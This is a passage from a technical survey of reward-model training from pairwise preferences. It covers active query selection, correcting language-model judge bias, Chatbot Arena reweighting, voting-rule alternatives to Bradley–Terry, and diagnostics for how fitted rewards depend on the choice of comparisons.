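Suppose people are indifferent to length, but the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time for coding questions and 40% for chat. If each topic supplies half the comparisons, the errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel, so b_ν is zero and the fitted weight on length is correctly zero. Now suppose selection raises coding's share of the comparisons to 80%. Then ω is 1.6 for coding and 0.4 for chat, and b_ξ is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−0.1) = 0.06. The judge now picks the longer answer 56% of the time overall, and the fitted weight on length is 0.24.

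Teams often calibrate a judge on human data, so that when it gives a 70% probability, people agree 70% of the time. Du and colleagues point out that this constrains the judge's average error only under the reference distribution. It doesn't guarantee that b_ν is zero, and even if it is, selection can make b_ξ nonzero.

Their remedy is to estimate the judge's bias together with the reward. People's choice probability is σ(X·θ), where θ holds the reward weights, and the judge's is σ(X·θ + W·a). W describes features that may sway the judge, and a measures how strongly they do. Statisticians call a a nuisance parameter, because the team must estimate it but doesn't want it for its own sake. With a single θ and a single a, the useful information about θ is

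A − C²/D.

Here A is the information about θ if the judge's bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. With several weights, the formula becomes A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ.

Suppose every pair differs by one unit of length, but the judge has a length bias on only some of them. With all choices near even, each query adds 0.25 to A. If a share s of the queries can trigger the bias, C and D are both 0.25s per query, so the useful information per query is 0.25(1 − s). Selecting queries by A alone would treat both kinds as equally useful, although the queries that trigger the bias can't separate people's taste for length from the judge's bias.

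Du and colleagues' nuisance-adjusted optimal design also accounts for which reward errors would change the trained model. It gives more weight to features that vary among the responses the model might write than to features that are always the same. The design minimises half the trace of G times the inverse of the useful information, where G contains those weights. Du and colleagues prove that this quantity, divided by the number of judge labels, is the lowest worst-case loss that any estimator can achieve near the true parameters in large samples. Their algorithm chooses queries from a finite pool by giving each candidate a fractional weight, rounding the weights to yes or no, and then swapping candidates as long as this improves the result. It selects all the queries before any of the new answers arrive.

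They tested it on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons that 17 language-model judges had also labeled. They tried 15 budgets, each combining 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and 15 random divisions of the data. Proxy regret measures the loss from training on the learned reward instead of a reference reward fitted to separate human choices.

| Selection rule | Proxy regret (×10⁻³) | Human choices predicted correctly |
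|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Closest split | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The matched design used the same model and final estimator as the adjusted design, so the 29.1% reduction in regret is due to adjusting the selection for bias. The adjusted design had lower regret in 14 of the 15 divisions and under all 15 budgets. The difference shrank as the number of judge labels grew. The new labels chosen by the closest-split rule made the reward worse.

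The method improved prediction of people's choices by only 0.05 percentage points over random selection. The budgets also exclude the 8,575 earlier comparisons, with both human and judge labels, from which the method learned what sways each judge. That is more than 16 times the largest human budget in the test. In a synthetic experiment, the adjusted design did worse than the matched one when such earlier data were scarce, because errors in the learned description of the judge's bias add a loss that can be greater under the adjusted design. The two designs were about equal when the earlier sample was as large as the new one, and the adjusted design did better when the earlier sample was twice as large.

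The theory also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward. The adjusted design can keep a judge's bias out of the reward, but it doesn't remove the effect of pair frequencies when people themselves disagree.

### Matchmaking in games

Online games have used active selection for decades. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a player with a predicted chance p of winning gets result o (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the player's rating rises by η(o − p) and the opponent's falls by the same amount, where the constant η sets the step size. Many sites then match players with similar ratings, which follows the closest-split rule, although they do it because close games are more fun.

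Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that Elo's final ratings depend on who plays whom unless Bradley–Terry holds exactly, just as a fitted reward depends on which items are compared. If the ratings also affect who plays whom, the values they tend towards shift as the ratings change. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the ratings may then fail to converge.

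Real games depart from Bradley–Terry. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the model on eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and Chatbot Arena. They split each dataset's games in half, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether adding those ratings as extra inputs improved predictions on the other half. If Bradley–Terry were true, the extra inputs would add only noise. They rejected the model on all eight datasets. The evidence is weaker for Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, where the standard version of the test detected no violation and they rejected the model only after constructing different inputs.

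Yet Elo often predicted results better than more flexible systems. On tennis, for example, its average log-loss was 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a method that estimates each pair's win rate separately. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into the error of the best Bradley–Terry fit and the added error from learning that fit. Estimating a separate win rate for every pair removes the first part, but 1,000 players form 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs never play each other. In simulations with many games per player, the flexible systems could predict better than Elo.

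Good predictions don't guarantee a correct overall ranking. With uniform matchmaking and unlimited games, Elo gives the Borda order. But Tang and colleagues show that with arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can put players in the wrong order even if a stronger player has at least as good a chance as a weaker one of beating every opponent.

### When labels are scarce

The best argument for active selection is that it can reduce noise enough to justify a small bias. Suppose n random comparisons estimate a score gap with a variance of 9/n, roughly the figure for the three-response example, and an active rule halves that variance but shifts the estimate 0.05 away from the team's target. The active rule has the smaller mean squared error as long as 4.5/n is greater than the squared bias of 0.0025, which means fewer than 1,800 comparisons. Above 1,800, the bias adds more error than the lower variance removes.

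Tang and colleagues support half of this argument by showing that a simple, misspecified model can beat a flexible one when data are sparse, but they don't compare active matchmaking with random matchmaking. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, which test the argument more directly, active selection still did better when the learner's model was only slightly wrong.

A reward model shares its parameters across all prompts, so its sampling error falls as the whole dataset grows, even if each response appears only once. But if the selection rule favours the same kind of pair on every prompt, the resulting bias doesn't average out. A team with 500,000 labels can therefore have a seriously biased reward model even with one comparison per prompt.

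Active selection is the better choice when each label is expensive, as with doctors' judgements, and annotators mostly agree. It also makes sense when the selection rule favours pairs that the team cares about anyway. In the three-response example, the closest-split rule collects thousands of direct comparisons between y1 and y2, which are the right data for a team that wants to know which of the two the majority prefers. Random selection is better when annotators disagree in ways the reward can't express, or when labels are so cheap that bias becomes the main source of error. It also suits a dataset that other teams will reuse, since active selection tailors the data to one model and target, which those teams may not share.

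### Safeguards during collection

A team that selects queries actively should still choose some at random. Sloman and colleagues recommend such exploratory queries. In the three-response example, suppose the closest-split rule picks 80% of queries and the other 20% are divided evenly among the three pairs. The direct pair then gets about 87% of all comparisons, 13 times as many as each of the others. The gap settles at about 0.025 instead of drifting across zero. A team that starts without direct comparisons also reaches 0.025, because the random queries soon correct the prediction that had kept the rule from comparing y1 with y2. Random queries make the result reproducible, but the team still has to decide whether it wants these comparison frequencies.

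The team can instead define the target independently of the selection rule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the scores as those whose gaps minimize the total squared error from the log-odds of all pairs, with every pair weighted equally. In the example, y1 then leads y2 by 0.41, whichever pairs the team asks about most. Selection can still affect the precision of the estimate, but it doesn't change the target, provided that the team can estimate every pair's choice probability.

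The team should also record the probability with which the rule selected each pair, calculated before the answer arrives. Inverse-probability weights need these numbers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives a rule for which they are easy to compute. It draws one response from the current model's distribution π and the other uniformly from the remaining m − 1 candidates, so it selects the pair a, b with probability

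[π(a) + π(b)]/(m − 1).

With four candidates that the model writes 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time, each pair that includes the most common response has a 26.7% chance of being selected, and each other pair has a 6.7% chance. Every pair the model could write has a known, positive chance. A rule that always takes the highest-ranked pair gives the others zero probability, and no weighting can recover pairs that are never selected. If this rule chooses 80% of the queries and the rest are drawn at random from the six pairs, the recorded probabilities are 83.3% for the top pair and 3.3% for each of the others. The log should also identify the candidate set and the reward model version used, because the probabilities change after every refit.

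Finally, the team should decide before seeing any results when it will stop collecting labels. If people are evenly divided between two responses and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level after every 100 comparisons, up to 1,000, it will wrongly find a significant difference about 19% of the time. The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of labels in advance. A team that wants to be able to stop early can instead set a required precision in advance, but it should not stop because one response has taken the lead.

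## Correcting for the way pairs were sampled

After collecting the labels, a team can change how much each pair counts, replace the Bradley–Terry fit with a rule that ignores how often each pair came up, or use information about the annotators to estimate people's average reward. These remedies have different targets, so they can give different results even when each works perfectly.

### Weighting towards a declared target

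The team first chooses a target share q_ij for each pair. It then multiplies the loss from each comparison by q_ij/w_ij, the pair's target share divided by its actual share. The pair's total weight becomes w_ij × q_ij/w_ij = q_ij, so with enough data the fitted reward approaches the one that sampling at the target shares would have produced. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

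Suppose a team collects 10,000 labels in the three-response example, where people split almost evenly between y1 and y2 and prefer both to y3. Of these labels, 9,800 compare y1 with y2, and 100 compare each of the other pairs. The unweighted fit gives r_1 − r_2 of about −0.004. To give the three pairs equal shares of the total weight, the team weights each comparison of y1 with y2 by (1/3)/0.98 = 0.34 and each of the others by (1/3)/0.01 = 33.3. The weighted fit gives r_1 − r_2 = 0.319, the same as under equal sampling.

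The price is precision. If comparison t has weight a_t, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ a_t)² / Σ a_t² = n / Σ (q_ij²/w_ij),

where the last sum runs over pairs. In this case it is

10,000 / [(1/9)(1/0.98 + 1/0.01 + 1/0.01)] = 448.

After weighting, the team's 10,000 labels give roughly the precision of 450, because 200 of them carry two-thirds of the weight. The formula is a rule of thumb, and the actual loss of precision differs from gap to gap. The estimate of the gap between y1 and y2 is about as precise as it would be with 1,150 evenly spread comparisons, while the estimate for y2 and y3 is only as precise as it would be with 350. Weighting widens the 95% interval for r_1 − r_2 from ±0.04 to ±0.17.

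Many analysts cap large weights to limit this loss of effective sample size. If the rare comparisons count only ten times as much as the common ones, the effective sample rises to about 4,700. But the direct pair then has 83% of the weight, and the gap settles near 0.04 instead of 0.319. Because a cap changes the target mix of pairs, a team that uses one should report each pair's resulting share of the weight.

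Weighting can't add a comparison that nobody made, so a team that compared y1 and y2 only with y3 gets the same gap of 1.237 whatever weights it uses.

Weighting also cannot show which target is right. Equal shares put y1 well ahead of y2, although people are indifferent between them. A team that cares mainly about the choice between y1 and y2 would do better to leave its lopsided data unweighted. Even when every target share is specified, the result still depends on the measure of error. The squared-error target in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* also counts every pair equally but gives a gap of 0.41.

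In most reward datasets each pair of responses appears only once, so the team has to weight kinds of pair rather than individual pairs. Suppose 90% of 100,000 comparisons are between a strong model's answer and a weak model's, and 10% are between two strong answers. Giving the two kinds equal total weight reduces the effective sample size to 36,000. The team must use judgement to choose the kinds, and the weights don't correct for uneven sampling within a kind. Weights also have little effect on a network flexible enough to match every training pair.

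### What Chatbot Arena does

The original method for Chatbot Arena included this correction. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs of models with unequal probabilities, favouring pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. When fitting the model, they divided each vote's loss by the probability of sampling its pair, to target a uniform distribution over pairs. They also used "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

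Later papers give conflicting descriptions of how the public leaderboard's scores are fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) describes a fit that uses weights only to handle ties, while *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes the reweighted fit from the 2024 paper. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies inverse-probability weights in its own analysis of the site's votes.

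The site's current practice is clearer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on July 23, 2025 the site adopted an "improved reweighting scheme", which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. According to the same entry, the change may bring wider intervals and more ties. No entry up to October 26, 2026 reverses the change, and LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes this reweighting.

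Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further and states that reweighting keeps Arena's scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. That holds only if voters have compared every pair in the target and the mix of prompts stays the same. In the earlier example, model A retired before model C arrived, so voters never compared the two, and reweighting would leave A wrongly ahead of C.

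The mix of prompts changes too. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles. These chats involve more coding and have longer, harder prompts. The site added terms to its statistical model for two biases it had found in these votes, but weighting pairs of models can't restore the earlier mix of prompts.

### Recovering some of the lost precision

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use a language-model judge to make up for scarce human votes. They note that the top model's possible ranks on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 ran from 1 to 29. Their method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of selecting its pair at that moment, so it also works with active selection. It then adds the judge's predictions on a large pool of prompts without human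 votes, and corrects those predictions using the prompts that have them.

For a single pair, the correction subtracts the judge's average error from its average prediction. Suppose the judge predicts that the first model wins 70% of the time across the pool, but it overestimates that model's win rate by 4 points on the prompts with human votes. The corrected estimate is 66%. This removes the judge's bias, and it also reduces noise if the judge's predictions track people's choices. If the judge explained half the variance in those choices, 100 votes on a rare pair would give about the same precision as nearly 200 votes without the judge. The method also estimates how much to rely on the judge, so a useless judge does no harm in large samples.

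In synthetic experiments, this reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53% at the same precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that with an imperfect judge the platform must keep sampling some pairs at random, so a judge can reduce the number of human votes on unpopular pairs but can't replace them entirely.

### Rules in which the counts cancel

A rule that uses each pair's win rate separately doesn't trade errors on one pair against errors on another, so pair frequencies don't affect its target. Gölz and colleagues study two such rules, both of which start from a matrix of margins:

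M_xy = (wins of x over y − wins of y over x) / (comparisons of x with y).

With enough data, M_xy approaches 2p_xy − 1. Collecting ten times as many comparisons of x with y multiplies the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the margin doesn't change.

Maximal lotteries is a voting rule that treats this matrix as a game. Two players each name a response, and each player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other's. The rule assigns each response a probability, and a player who names responses with those probabilities never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. Nash learning from human feedback has language models play the same game and keeps both players close to the reference model.

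In the three-response example, y2 beats both of the others, so maximal lotteries always picks y2 under any design that covers all three pairs. This is an extreme outcome for a majority of only 50.2% over y1. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, y1 would beat y2 by chance about 40% of the time and get all the probability instead. The penalty in Nash learning makes the result less extreme. With a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a reference model that is equally likely to write each of the three responses, the trained model writes y1 about 49% of the time, y2 about 50% and y3 less than 1%.

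Theorem 7 of the same paper bounds how much average utility Nash learning can lose, again with utilities between 0 and 1 and choices of decisiveness s. The proof has three steps:

- The game is symmetric, so the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the permitted distance of the reference model. That includes the policy with the highest average utility.
- On the range that matters, two straight lines bound σ from above and below. Writing U for average utility, it follows that p_xy − 1/2 is at most s[U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)], where ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.
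- Since the Nash policy's win rate against the best policy is at least 1/2, the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the Nash policy.

For s = 5 the factor is about 2.5. The argument does not use pair frequencies, and Gölz and colleagues extend it to any sampling method that gives every pair a positive chance of being drawn. The earlier bound of 6.4 for the Bradley–Terry fit required independent draws and no limit on how far the model could move. If each person gives one anonymous comparison and there are many responses, no voting rule can guarantee a factor below 2.5.

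In the earlier chain of five responses, a team that compares only neighbours ranks the worst response, a5, first, although its average value is only 0.244. If the team also compares the other pairs often enough to measure their margins, but these comparisons remain a tiny share of the data, the Bradley–Terry order hardly changes. Maximal lotteries, however, picks a2 a little over half the time, a1 about a third of the time and a3 otherwise, for an average value of about 0.325, compared with 0.333 for the best response.

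How often a pair is sampled still affects the precision of its margin, so a pair with 100 labels remains poorly measured. Language poses a bigger difficulty because almost every pair of responses is new. A network has to predict the margins from the texts, and if its capacity is limited, its errors depend on which pairs it saw in training. The theorem excludes this problem by treating one prompt at a time and assuming the win rates are known.

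These rules can also assign different probabilities to the same responses when the candidate set changes. If two-thirds of people prefer x to y, maximal lotteries picks x every time. Add a response z that beats x by two to one and loses to y by two to one, and the three form a cycle. Each then gets a third of the probability, so x and y are equally likely even though nobody's preference between them has changed. But adding copies of z doesn't increase z's total probability, because a player gains nothing by switching between copies, and removing a response with zero probability doesn't require changing the other probabilities.

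### Estimating the average reward

A majority can outvote a minority whose preference is much stronger. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y by 3 points of reward and 40% prefer y to x by 10. Then x wins 57% of comparisons, so both Bradley–Terry and maximal lotteries favour x, although y's average reward is 2.2 points higher.

Reweighting can't reveal this, because the earlier impossibility result for anonymous choices also covers Bradley–Terry annotators. Their choices carry some information about strength of preference, since they choose more consistently when the reward gap is large, but averaging over people hides it. Suppose a quarter of people prefer x to y by 5 points and the rest prefer y to x by about 0.68. Half of all choices go to x, whose average reward is 0.74 higher than y's. If we swap the names of x and y, half of all choices still go to x, but its average reward is now 0.74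 lower. Single anonymous choices therefore can't distinguish the two populations.

Shirali and colleagues show what a second label from the same person adds. Suppose 60% of choices favour x. If everyone had the same preferences, a person asked twice would independently choose x both times in 36% of cases. If the true figure is 45%, the extra 9 points are the variance of the choice probability across people. Dividing by the squared slope of σ turns this into an estimate of V, the variance of people's reward gaps. The average gap m then approximately satisfies

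p = σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. DPO uses only the first term. A team rarely asks anyone the same question twice, so it would train a model on linked labels from different questions to predict how often the same person makes both choices.

This correction is partial. The two coin-toss populations are mirror images with the same variance, so a second label can't show which response has the higher average. In a synthetic test with three types of people, standard DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues didn't test the correction on a language model.

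Shirali and colleagues can recover the average reward gap exactly if every type of annotator labels each pair. If equally common types each follow Bradley–Terry, the odds that all of them choose y1 rather than all choose y2 are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps. In the three-response example, the gaps of +5 and −6 sum to −1, and dividing by the two types gives the correct average of −0.5. But the two types agree on only 0.9% of queries, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss of this kind that fits the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard all disagreements.

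They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model with three simulated types that preferred long, short or medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% for standard training, and DPO improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the labels they discarded.

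A more practical method is to fit one reward model per type, average the rewards, relabel the dataset with the average and then run DPO. This uses every label. It also removes the dependence on frequencies, because each type's choices fit Bradley–Terry even though the population's don't. It works even for the team that never compared y1 with y2. From the comparisons with y3, the first type's gap between y1 and y2 is 4 − (−1) = 5 and the second's is 1 − 7 = −6, which again gives an average of −0.5.

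Strong preferences take many labels to measure, however, because nearly every label gives the same answer. Even with direct comparisons, the team would need about 2,100 labels from each type to estimate that average to within 0.5. The team must also know the types, for instance from a questionnaire, and people within a type may still differ.

A deeper objection is that rewards learned from choices depend on how consistently annotators choose as well as how strongly they feel. If the second type's annotators work hastily and their gaps shrink by half, −6 becomes −3, the average becomes +1, and y1 moves ahead of y2. Choice data alone cannot show whether these annotators care less or are less careful.

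Some alternatives to the average are less well defined. Choices reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off type depends on constants that nobody can observe. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, avoids this problem. They prefer to weight each person equally but accept that a policymaker might favour disadvantaged groups.

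### Choosing between the corrections

| Correction | Data it needs | Main cost | Independence it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting to a declared target | Comparisons of every pair in the target, with known sampling probabilities or shares | Wider intervals | Invariance to pair frequencies, and independence of irrelevant matches for the order if all pairs count equally |
| Maximal lotteries or Nash learning | A win margin for every pair, measured or predicted | No scores, and a harder training problem | Invariance to pair frequencies |
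| Averaging rewards by type | Each annotator's type, and a connected comparison graph within each type | More labels and a model per type | Invariance to pair frequencies and to the candidate set, if each type follows Bradley–Terry |

None of them fully meets Arrow's condition. Averaging comes closest, since the order of two responses depends only on people's rewards for those two. But it uses the strength of people's preferences, and Arrow's condition allows only their order.

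Weighting is the best method to try first on an existing anonymous dataset, because it needs no new labels and leaves the rest of the training pipeline unchanged. A team should calculate the effective sample size first. If it is too small, buying labels for the rare pairs is usually better than capping the weights. In the example with 10,000 labels, another 900 comparisons of each rare pair would raise the effective sample size from about 450 to about 4,300.

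Nash learning suits a team that only needs a trained model and suspects that majority preferences form cycles. Averaging by type is worth the extra expense when a few known groups want very different things and the team has decided that strength of feeling should count. The team has to make that decision before collecting data, because it can't average by type later if the dataset lacks annotator identifiers.

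## Testing for dependence on the queries and reporting it

Someone who inherits a finished reward model can still test how much its scores depend on the query design. Some tests need only the existing comparisons and the fitted scores, others require refitting the model, and the most direct one requires new labels. It makes sense to run them in that order.

### Predicted and observed win rates

The easiest test compares the predicted win rate with the observed one for each pair of responses. Comparing each response's total wins would not work, because the fitted model always matches those totals.

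Suppose a dataset for the three-response example has 400 comparisons of each pair, and y1 beats y2 in 199 of them, y1 beats y3 in 343, and y2 beats y3 in 254. The observed rates are 49.8%, 85.8% and 63.5%, but the fitted model predicts 57.9%, 77.6% and 71.6%. Each prediction is off by about 8 percentage points, while the standard error of a rate based on 400 comparisons is at most 2.5 points, so the model does not fit the data.

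Where each pair appears only once, the tester has to group pairs by kind, such as "two strong answers" or "one long and one short", and compare the average predicted and actual choice rates within each group. The comparisons should be held out from training, since a large network may have memorised its training labels. If people choose the higher-scoring response less often than predicted in every group, the model may be overconfident, and dividing all scores by a constant would fix much of the problem. Large errors on kinds of pair that were rare in training are more worrying, because a misspecified model produces them when its fit favours the common pairs.

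Bakshi and colleagues had to multiply the predicted log-odds by 1.09 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.14) to match the real ones on held-out Chatbot Arena votes between related models. Ties need a separate check, because counting a tie as half a win for each side hides errors in how often a model predicts ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that two standard statistical models with a single parameter for ties had errors of more than 10% in predicting how often Arena voters declared a tie.

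### The triangle check

By the product rule, the log-odds around any triangle of compared pairs should sum to zero, apart from noise. More generally, Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores can match all the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in the comparison graph. A design that compares only strong answers with weak ones has no triangles, but a tester can use its four-sided loops in the same way.

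With the counts above, the sum is

log(199/201) + log(254/146) + log(57/343) = −0.01 + 0.55 − 1.79 = −1.25.

The variance of each term is approximately 1/wins + 1/losses. The three variances are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.020, which add up to 0.041, so the standard error is 0.20. The sum is more than six standard errors from zero, which is a clear failure. The size of the sum matches the earlier difference between the direct and indirect gaps.

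The standard error assumes independent choices. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of Arena votes in their 2024 data was 1.71 times what independent choices would give. The same increase in variance here would raise the standard error to 0.27, and the sum would still be 4.7 standard errors from zero.

Uneven counts weaken the check. With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, the sum would be about 18 standard errors from zero. If 9,800 of them were between y1 and y2, it would be only 3.5 standard errors away. Small violations are even harder to detect. In the earlier mixture whose two types agreed on the ranking, the sum is only 0.026 in size. It would take about 150,000 comparisons of each pair to put that sum two standard errors from zero, but missing a violation that small does little harm.

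Ten responses form 120 triangles, and about six would be more than two standard errors from zero by chance. A single overall test avoids this problem. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, square the difference between each pair's observed and fitted margin, weight it by the number of comparisons, and add up the results. Their tests are mainly for data in which judges say how much better one item is. When judges only choose the better item, the usual chi-squared test tests overall fit. In the example, its statistic is 39, above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

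Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic is always zero on a graph without loops. They also warn that when counts are very uneven, the heavily compared pairs determine most of the test's power. Passing the test on such data is therefore weak evidence about the rarely compared pairs.

The same idea works for a whole leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues compared direct log-odds with those implied by shared opponents, the slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate between related models to within 3 points. With votes against other opponents, the error stayed at 2.5 points no matter how many votes there were.

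A triangle can fail because people disagree or because their attention is limited, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's advantage is hard to notice, so people prefer A to each of the others only 52% of the time. They prefer B to C 60% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks B first, even though A is better and a majority prefers it to each of the others. Xing found loop sums in Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise and suggests limited attention as an explanation. Bakshi and colleagues object that limited attention should make votes between similar models closer to even, and they found the opposite.

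Passing the test doesn't show that the reward is right. If every annotator gives a fixed bonus to familiar formatting, the loop sums can all be zero even though the reward includes that bonus.

### Refitting with something left out or reweighted

The next test is to remove one candidate, or every response from one source, and refit the reward. In the three-response example, the gap between y1 and y2 is 0.32 with y3 in the data and −0.01 without it. The reward fails the test if the gaps between the remaining responses change by more than noise can explain. To measure the noise, the tester should also refit after deleting the same number of comparisons at random.

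Near-copies are good candidates for removal. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each annotator gives similar rewards to responses with similar content. If so, deleting one of two near-copies removes almost no information about what people want. But if the dataset contains y3 in two wordings and the team compares every pair equally often, deleting one wording reduces the gap between y1 and y2 from 0.51 to 0.32, and this change comes entirely from the sampler.

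Another test is to refit the reward model under two weightings that a sensible team might choose, such as equal weight for each kind of pair and weight in proportion to how often the deployed model produces that kind. The tester then counts how many pairs in a fixed test set change order. Training noise alone would reverse some pairs. If 9% reverse between the two weightings and 6% reverse between two runs with the same weighting, noise may account for most of the reversals.

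Reports should give the change in the size of the reward gaps along with the count of reversed pairs. In the three-response example, going from lopsided to equal weights reverses only the nearly tied pair, but it also widens that pair's gap enough to matter after training.

Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of compute. It takes less to keep the language model frozen and refit only a linear reward on its embeddings. The result then describes a more limited model, which may depend on how the comparisons are weighted more than the full model does.

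### Asking about pairs the graph never joined

The strongest test is to ask people to compare pairs that the design left out. The team that compared y1 and y2 only with y3 learned a reward that predicts y1 beats y2 77.5% of the time. If 200 annotators compare y1 with y2 directly, about half will choose each. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so 200 labels are enough to reject the reward, even if it fits millions of comparisons with y3 perfectly.

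An ordinary held-out set can't test for dependence on the queries, so Bakshi and colleagues ran two tests, one holding out a fifth of the votes and the other holding out every vote on a fifth of the model pairs. Several flexible models with a few parameters per language model barely improved on Bradley–Terry on the held-out votes and did worse on the unseen pairs. A model that fits the compared pairs better may therefore predict other pairs less well.

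For a reward model, the new pairs should resemble the comparisons it will make during training, such as between two good answers from the current language model. A few hundred pairs for each important kind of prompt are enough to find large errors.

### The conditional-independence diagnostic

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the chosen response helps predict the rejected one for the same prompt, which doesn't require repeated comparisons. Their theorem implies that Bradley–Terry holds if the two responses are independent given the prompt. If one helps predict the other, the theorem no longer guarantees that Bradley–Terry holds. One warning sign they give is that a developer wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one, so the two share most of their text.

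The diagnostic can rule out misspecification in a dataset, but finding dependence doesn't prove it. If annotators only ever compare A with B, a chosen A always comes with a rejected B, yet one score for each option fits the data exactly.

To test whether two responses depend on each other beyond what the prompt explains, a tester could measure one feature, such as length, in both responses, subtract what the prompt alone predicts, and correlate the remainders. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be detectable. Pukdee and colleagues mention Fisher's z-test, which works this way, and kernel-based tests for simple settings, but caution that testing may be difficult with high-dimensional preference data. If an embedding has 4,000 numbers, there are 16 million correlations between the two responses, and about 800,000 of them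 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Two responses can also depend on each other without being correlated. And if each prompt has only one pair, it is hard to tell whether the responses depend on each other or only on the prompt.

The diagnostic is therefore most useful for reviewing how a developer generated the pairs. Passing a test on a few features doesn't establish independence.

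### Why two reward models disagree

Two laboratories that train reward models for the same purpose may get different scores for at least four reasons:

| Source of disagreement | How to measure it alone | Effect of collecting more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Retrain on identical data | Usually shrinks |
| Finite labels | Have the same annotators label the same pairs again, then retrain | Shrinks towards zero |
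| Different annotators | Have a second panel label the same pairs | Remains if the panels want different things |
| Query design | Change the pairs or their frequencies and nothing else | Remains if the model is misspecified |

The seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 pairs and compared their scores for the same responses. The median variance was above 3.8 on all four test sets, a standard deviation of about 2 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 2-point difference multiplies the odds that one response is preferred to another by more than seven. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses also varied, so the models differed by more than an added constant.

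But the ten models were linear layers on one frozen language model, trained together for half a pass through the data. Fitting such a layer is a convex problem, so long training would normally bring all ten to nearly the same solution. Much of the spread may therefore come from differences in starting weights that the short training did not remove. Ten separately trained networks might differ from one another more or less than these layers did.

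Melikidze and colleagues found that scores on a reward-model benchmark had a standard deviation of only 0.011 across five seeds, but 0.072 on the part that tests near-ties. Average accuracy can therefore be stable even when accuracy on near-ties varies. Repeating their DPO training with the same seed gave about as much variation as changing the seed, because calculations on several graphics processors don't always round in the same way. A single run with a fixed seed is therefore still subject to this variation.

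The amount of seed noise also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained language models on political preferences, using the same examples with three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the models' agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and training methods. This sixfold range suggests that a team should measure its own seed noise instead of using a published figure, although the models in the study were not reward models.

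### Dropped votes and inconsistent annotators

The result from a large dataset can depend on a few labels. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard. For each pair of closely ranked models, the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between them. It then deletes the most influential votes and refits the ranking to confirm the change. The method can miss fragile rankings, but any it confirms this way are certain to be fragile.

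| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 |
| Professional basketball games | 109,892 | 17 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 |

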